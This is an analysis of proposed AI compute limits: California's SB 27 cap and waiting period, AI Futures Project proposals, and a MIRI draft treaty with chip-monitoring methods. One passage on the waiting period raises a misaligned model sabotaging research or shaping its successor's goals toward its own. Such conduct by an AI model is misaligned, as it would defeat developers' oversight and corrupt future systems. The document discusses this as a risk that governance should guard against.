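The two limits apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Anthropic would meet the spending threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $4.1 billion on research compute alone in 2025.

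Both limits would start on 1 April 2027. The cap is the maximum percentage of a developer's compute that may go to frontier research and development, which includes training runs, experiments and AI agents that help with the research.

The waiting period begins when a developer last changes a model's parameters. Until it ends, the developer may train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier architectures or training methods. Any change to the parameters restarts the period, so a developer might put off fixing a small flaw in a model that its researchers already rely on.

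Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, doing research and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). The reports would describe the capabilities of the developers' frontier models and include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work.

The California Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. From July 2027, it could also slow AI progress in other ways or require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this power could extend to an absolute limit on how capable models may become (*RTFB*). The office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping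 Human Control of AI Act*.

### Why the bill has two limits

A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect. Suppose a developer that uses half its compute for research must cut that share to 5%, a tenfold reduction. The production function from the debate over automated research gives a rough estimate of the effect. With the same staff, the pace of progress falls to 32% of its former level if ρ is 0, and to 24% if ρ is −0.4.

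Once AI agents do all the research, the cap limits the number of agents as well as their experiments, because running the agents counts as research compute. Research then proceeds at a tenth of its uncapped pace. But if automated research is extremely fast, slowing it tenfold may not leave much time. An advance that would have taken two weeks would take 20 weeks, which adds about four months. An earlier advance that would have taken human researchers a year would take three to four years under the same cap.

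A constant cap therefore adds the most time while AI is still fairly weak. In its August 2026 set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project says it wants the opposite. It thinks the risk is greatest late in the process, and that extra time is also worth more then, because more capable AI could help with safety research.

A waiting period has little effect at first. If AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimates, even a complete ban on AI help would reduce that pace by only about 40%, and using a model several months old would preserve some of the benefit. If AI later makes research 20 times as fast, losing access to the newest models will matter far more. With a nine-month wait, a model that finishes training today can't help build its successor until the wait ends, however capable it is. After that, the rule doesn't limit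 how much the model can achieve, so one good enough to run a research programme on its own could still make very fast progress.

The delay has two other advantages, according to the AI Futures Project. A misaligned model could not sabotage research or shape the next model's goals to match its own until the delay ended. The public would also get new models before the company's researchers could use them for AI research, so society would have more warning of what the models can do.

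### From an open letter to a bill

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". About a week later, the AI Futures Project published proposals for what the United States could do on its own.

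It offered four options. The simplest was a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. The second was to set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. Under the third, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The last would cap each company's risk, for example at a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The AI Futures Project thought this option would work best if done well, but would take the most preparation and be easier for a government to abuse, because it depends on the assessors' judgement.

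In August, Lifland and colleagues recommended choosing either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule, but not both. SB 27 combines a cap on research with a waiting period, and they now say the two go well together, because the cap works immediately and the waiting period works best after companies have automated research. They add that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently called the second rule a "waiting period". He did so in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in a passage on steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily.

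### The August proposal for a developer with 1 million chips

The August proposal suggested reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. A developer with 1 million chips would have to divide them as follows.

| Use | Share | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | at least 70% | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | at least 25% | 250,000 |
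| Training, experiments and AI agents that improve capabilities | at most 5% | 50,000 |

At the chip speed and utilisation used earlier for the Llama example, a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 50,000 chips for about 290 days, leaving none for experiments. If only a tenth of the chips were used for the final run, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, the run would take almost eight years.

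The minimum share of compute for customers lets companies keep earning money, but they could try to use that compute for research. For example, a developer could sell access to another company, have that company generate training data, and then buy the data. The AI Futures Project would therefore ask developers not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check how it used its chips.

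Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also helps improve capabilities, and a company knows far more about its own research than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results. A company that used these 250,000 chips for capability research would then pay the full cost of its discoveries and have to share them with its competitors.

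A company may keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them through publication. Researchers would then learn less from the experiments about the company's newest models. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture. It would also start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities. In its forecasts, it assumes that the full 25% would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on direct research, or 50,000 more chips in the example.

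SB 27 doesn't require developers to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers. If its cap were 5%, a developer with one million chips could divide the other 950,000 between customers and safety research however it liked, unless the Office of Emergency Services set a minimum for safety research. The bill also caps research compute as a percentage of the developer's total, so a developer that doubled its fleet to serve more customers could double its research compute too.

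### The exemption for smaller models

The bill's supporters worry most about its exemption from both limits for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model just below this threshold to outperform the older, larger models that a company could use after waiting several months. The company could then do its research with the smaller model, and the waiting period would barely slow it down.

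Whether they are right depends on the rate of algorithmic progress and the size of the older model. The table shows the most training compute an older model could have used without being better than a new one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Older model after a 9-month wait (FLOP) | Older model after an 18-month wait (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
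| 10-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-fold | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁷ |

With a nine-month wait, a company would still do better to use an older model as large as Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, even at the fastest of these rates of algorithmic progress. With an 18-month wait, the small new model would be the better choice at either of the two faster rates. The exemption therefore becomes more valuable as the waiting period gets longer, although a longer wait is meant to be stricter. It would also become more valuable if automated research sped up algorithmic progress.

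The exemption could weaken the cap even more. A developer with 1 million of these chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours, so it could train many models just below the threshold. If training them didn't count as frontier research, the cap would hardly limit it. The $1 billion test also counts only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that moved enough of its research to smaller models could escape the cap entirely.

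Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would not burden small companies if the law still covered only developers that spend $1 billion a year on research. But the spending threshold would have to count research on smaller models too, or companies could still avoid the law.

### Counting, checking and punishing

The bill measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose half of a company's chips do research at 40% utilisation, while the other half serve customers at 10%. Research then accounts for 80% of the operations the chips perform, but only 50% of those they could perform at top speed. The company would prefer the second method because it gives research a smaller share. It could also lower the reported share by choosing which chips to use for research, and Lifland and colleagues note that companies with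 a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this.

Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state agency would have no power to audit the companies itself. The AI Futures Project suggested in August that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their compute, but only if the government was willing to impose harsh penalties.

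SB 27's penalties may be too weak for that. Only the attorney general could enforce it, by seeking court orders or civil fines. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage. At $1 million a day, one continuing violation would cost $365 million a year, less than 3% of the $13 billion a year that OpenAI was spending on compute by mid-2025.

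Developers could also let other companies do the research. A startup could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and this use would not count towards the developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the results would reach the developer, for instance if it later bought the startup. They also think the definition of the waiting period is good but somewhat vague. Regulators would have to decide, for example, when a model's output has "materially" improved a training process.

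The limits may also come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks there is a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by May 2027, a month after the limits would start and two months before the Office of Emergency Services would get its wider powers. The other authors expect it later in 2027. They think that hoping for an extra year or so is quite optimistic, even if the bill works well.

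An April start would require unusually fast work, because the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent. Governor Gavin Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have both said they support new AI measures, but that doesn't commit either of them to this one.

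### The case against the bill

Most of the early reactions Mowshowitz collected were favourable, including some from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the commentator known as Roon had doubts about capping a percentage of compute. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but says he would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He thinks there is no longer time to avoid that risk.

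Developers could use new models for safety work during the bill's waiting period, so the difficulty of separating safety from capability research would be a problem from the first day. A company could call a project safety research even if it would also help train a better model. In August, the AI Futures Project preferred to exempt safety research from the nine-month rule, but only if companies couldn't easily abuse the exemption. SB 27 includes the exemption but doesn't require companies to publish the work.

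The bill would also have an economic cost. Epoch AI has estimated how well training compute can replace inference compute. By that estimate, a developer that could use only 5% of its compute for training would need about 2.3 times as much total compute to offer the same quality of service as one that split its compute evenly between training and inference. The cost could be higher, because the developer would also run fewer experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the short run, customers might benefit from the chips that the cap freed up, especially while services are short of capacity. But the bill is meant to slow improvement in AI, so its supporters have to show that the extra safety is worth the economic cost.

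The limits apply to the leading companies and leave smaller rivals free, so the objection that rules for frontier companies protect them from competition is less convincing here. Mowshowitz expects the bill to put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Those companies could object more convincingly that a rival spending just under $1 billion a year on research could catch up with them while avoiding the cap.

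Federal law could override the bill before it has much effect. The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after passage. SB 27 regulates development directly, and its supporters expect the most dangerous period to begin in 2027, so a three-year block could defeat its purpose. But nobody has formally introduced the federal draft, and Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass limits like these. A national rule would be harder for companies to escape by moving their research out of California, but waiting for one makes sense only if Congress is likely to act soon.

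The strongest objection is that the bill would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead in capabilities at about 4 to 8 months. It also estimated that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese developers rely on American algorithms and train on the outputs of American models. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. Racing ahead might not preserve the lead anyway, since American companies can't yet reliably protect their models from theft by foreign governments.

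The waiting period could weaken part of this defence. Under SB 27, a developer could sell a new model immediately but would have to wait before using it for its own research. Chinese companies could start training on the model's answers before its developer was allowed to use those answers to improve its training methods. A developer could avoid this by keeping the model private until the wait ended, but it would earn nothing from the model in the meantime, and the public would lose the early warning that the AI Futures Project values.

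Deciding when to relax the limits would also require good information about Chinese AI, which a state emergency office is poorly placed to gather. The AI Futures Project thinks that even with better information, the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down on its own. An agreement that also slowed China could last much longer.

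## A proposed international limit on training, and what would erode it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that would bind the United States, China and eventually nearly all other countries (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades.

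The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This ceiling is a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. At the rental prices used earlier, a run at the ceiling would cost $1 million to $2 million.

### What the draft would require

| Training run (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in advance |
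| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

A developer whose run needs approval would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Further training has a separate limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed the ceiling by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they set the ceiling below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous.

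Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster could therefore train small models but would take a very long time to exceed the ceiling.

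Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. States would also restrict research into more efficient chips, better training methods for general-purpose models, and ways to train outside monitored sites.

The United States and China would run the coalition at first, and each could veto its decisions. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the agreement of both, so under the current text either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its own intelligence services to watch the other.

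### Why the limit is on training

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, explains this choice in a later analysis, *The Closing Window* (2026). He writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can find a cluster of 10,000 chips by its size and power consumption, but finding every small cluster that could run a finished model is much harder. The leading open models take up about 1 terabyte, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so one of these models would fit on a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

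A developer also can't prove that it has deleted a model. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves intermediate versions, and the developer could easily have kept one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If governments waited until a catastrophically dangerous model existed, they would have to monitor how people use chips as well as what they train.

A government that adopted the treaty today would have good reason to monitor AI research done by the strongest existing models. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought existing models were not obviously good enough at research for this to be a concern, which made monitoring easier. METR has since found signs that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

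### What would end the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI, and judges how easily each could be reversed.

| Judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less training compute or gain dangerous abilities from more inference compute; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of a model that can operate and spread without people |
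| Difficult to reverse | Loss of track of existing chips; loss of track of chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspection; lack of enforcement |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they follow a sensible pattern. Governments can change their policies, while knowledge and software are almost impossible to take back once people have copied them. Hardware falls in between. Barnett thinks its widespread distribution might be irreversible in practice, but AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so if governments controlled new production, the chips they had lost track of would gradually matter less.

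Small clusters of existing chips would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect difficulty with clusters of fewer than 100. Their treaty text gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but in an appendix they say they expect the smallest ones to take until the second year.

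By their figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the ceiling in 12 days. But the same chips would take 16 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4, so a hidden cluster of this size is mainly a threat if better algorithms let it do much more with the same compute.

### Distributed training

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. In distributed training, groups of chips at different sites work on their own for longer and combine their results only occasionally. If this worked well enough at large scale, many small clusters could together do a training run that the treaty bans.

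*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a study reporting that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. By the Chinchilla rule, training a model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1% of the ceiling. Nobody knows whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier, but the large AI companies are also working on it. They have a legitimate use for it, because one site may not have enough power for their largest training runs.

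Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the number of chips allowed. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for secret training runs. Most of these measures would make the treaty more intrusive, and Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the traffic checks. One sceptic cited by Ansari argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling distributed computing in general. This objection goes too far while frontier training depends on huge sites, but it would become serious if training no longer needed them.

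### The ceiling and better algorithms

Scher and colleagues assume, as a slow rate, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. At that rate, governments would have to cut both the ceiling on training compute and the largest cluster allowed without monitoring to a third every year to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. The cluster limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. The same fall would take 14 months at a tenfold rate, and 11 months at the 20-fold rate that Scher estimates elsewhere for catching up with existing models.

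Eventually, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. The alternative is to restrict research so that algorithms improve more slowly. If restrictions cut the rate of improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the unmonitored cluster would take almost seven years to shrink to one H100.

The ceiling itself might slow the decline somewhat, because some inventions, like the transformer, help mainly in large training runs. But relying on this would be risky, since other inventions work equally well at any scale.

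### Whether governments could restrict research

The strongest reason to think states could monitor frontier research is that few people do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to progress. States could track these people's careers, interview them, put auditors in high-risk organisations, and offer protection and asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors could also look for unapproved methods in the training runs they supervise.

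Many researchers would probably obey a ban, and companies couldn't easily hire, publish or raise money for banned work. There are also precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. In the 1990s, an international centre helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

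Small groups would be much harder to stop. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the past discoveries that Barnett catalogued, and the treaty leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored. Inspecting data centres would therefore not reveal much of the banned research. There are also many more people to watch outside the leading companies. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

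Officials would also have to decide which research to ban. The treaty would permit research on a specific use, such as medical diagnosis, if the work didn't advance general abilities. But a better training method developed for medicine might work just as well for a general-purpose model, and the developer would know this before the regulator did. The international body could revise the ban as cases arose, though often only after a developer had discovered such a method.

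Automated AI researchers would weaken the restrictions further, because there would be no careers to track and no people to interview. States would then have to monitor what models do, which the limit on training was meant to avoid. Research restrictions could probably slow progress at large companies, but they couldn't guarantee that a small group or a secret state programme had stopped its research. States would still need to lower the treaty's limit on training from time to time.

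### What hardware can verify today

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor AI chips, verify claims about their use or enforce limits. The ratings are Ansari's own and are based on published research, so secret government or company work could be further ahead.

Inspectors can already visit data centres, measure their power consumption, check cloud companies' billing records and monitor chip factories. Software can also identify AI training from patterns in power and network use. In one study, such software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to disguise their training.

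It should soon be possible to check where a chip is. The chip would answer coded messages from several dozen servers in known places, and the delay in each reply would show the farthest the chip could be from that server, since no signal travels faster than light. Setting this up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million.

It is much harder to verify what a chip is calculating. Ansari identifies six methods as the core of a multilateral treaty. Only two, physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain, are usable now. The other four need more research:

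- meters on the chip that count its operations
- records that prove how a developer trained a model
- a tamper-resistant processor that checks everything entering or leaving the chip
- switches that disable a chip without regular authorisation

Developing such devices would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years. Work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough to impose these devices until between 2032 and 2036, so even an immediate start might be too late. The devices would certainly arrive too late for a treaty meant to precede the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

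The draft would at first rely on inspectors, cameras and slower connections between chips, rather than on the new devices. Slower connections would restrict training more than running a model, because training currently needs much faster ones. If these methods weren't good enough, owners would have to switch off their chips, and inspectors would confirm that they had. A treaty today could therefore be strict, but it would need many inspectors or give up some useful computing. Slower connections will also become a less reliable safeguard if distributed training improves.

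No device needs to withstand every attack. A government with a specialist laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. Ansari therefore recommends devices that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. A hidden flaw added during manufacture would be more dangerous because it could affect a whole production run.

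### Objections and replies

Under the treaty, people would forgo the benefits of better general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, and that the coalition could exempt safe projects such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ceiling. They accept the remaining loss because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. But many researchers think the risk is lower than that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, only 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

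Inspection would expose military and commercial secrets. Proponents point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted hundreds of inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and that American regulators keep two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The draft would give foreign inspectors less access to military data centres and allow more automated checks there. But those checks are the least developed part of the technology, and a military site is an obvious place for a secret programme.

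Some critics worry about concentrated power, because two governments would control the limits and every member state would have to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, since a private company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Ansari adds that remote switches would give chip-producing countries power over those that import chips. Several governments could share control of the switches, but nobody has worked out in detail how.

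A state could also cheat, leave or refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, they might have a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would therefore stop selling chips to outsiders and could impose sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the treaty would permit cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

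These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, so the treaty would last only as long as both still wanted it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They also considered destroying the chips, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it because the world would lose the use of existing AI.

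### Talks in 2026

Scher and colleagues expect that governments would adopt the treaty in stages. They describe a possible path that begins with joint declarations and some sharing of information. The United States and China would then set up secure communication channels, exchange data-centre locations in confidence and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate the ceiling only after these steps.

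Talks in 2026 covered parts of the first two stages. At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they established a regular dialogue, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements of these arrangements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention chips or training runs.

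In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The commitment covers the use of AI, so it wouldn't limit the size of the models either country trains.

Britain wants a broader agreement when it leads the G20 in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to accept that people must always keep control of AI. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of these is a limit on compute. AISI gave a reason to consider one, warning that there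 is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Advance notice of large training runs would be a modest way to bring compute into these talks, and the two governments could send the notices through the new channel between Washington and Beijing. But the American government no longer requires its own developers to give such notice, so it would first have to start collecting the information again.
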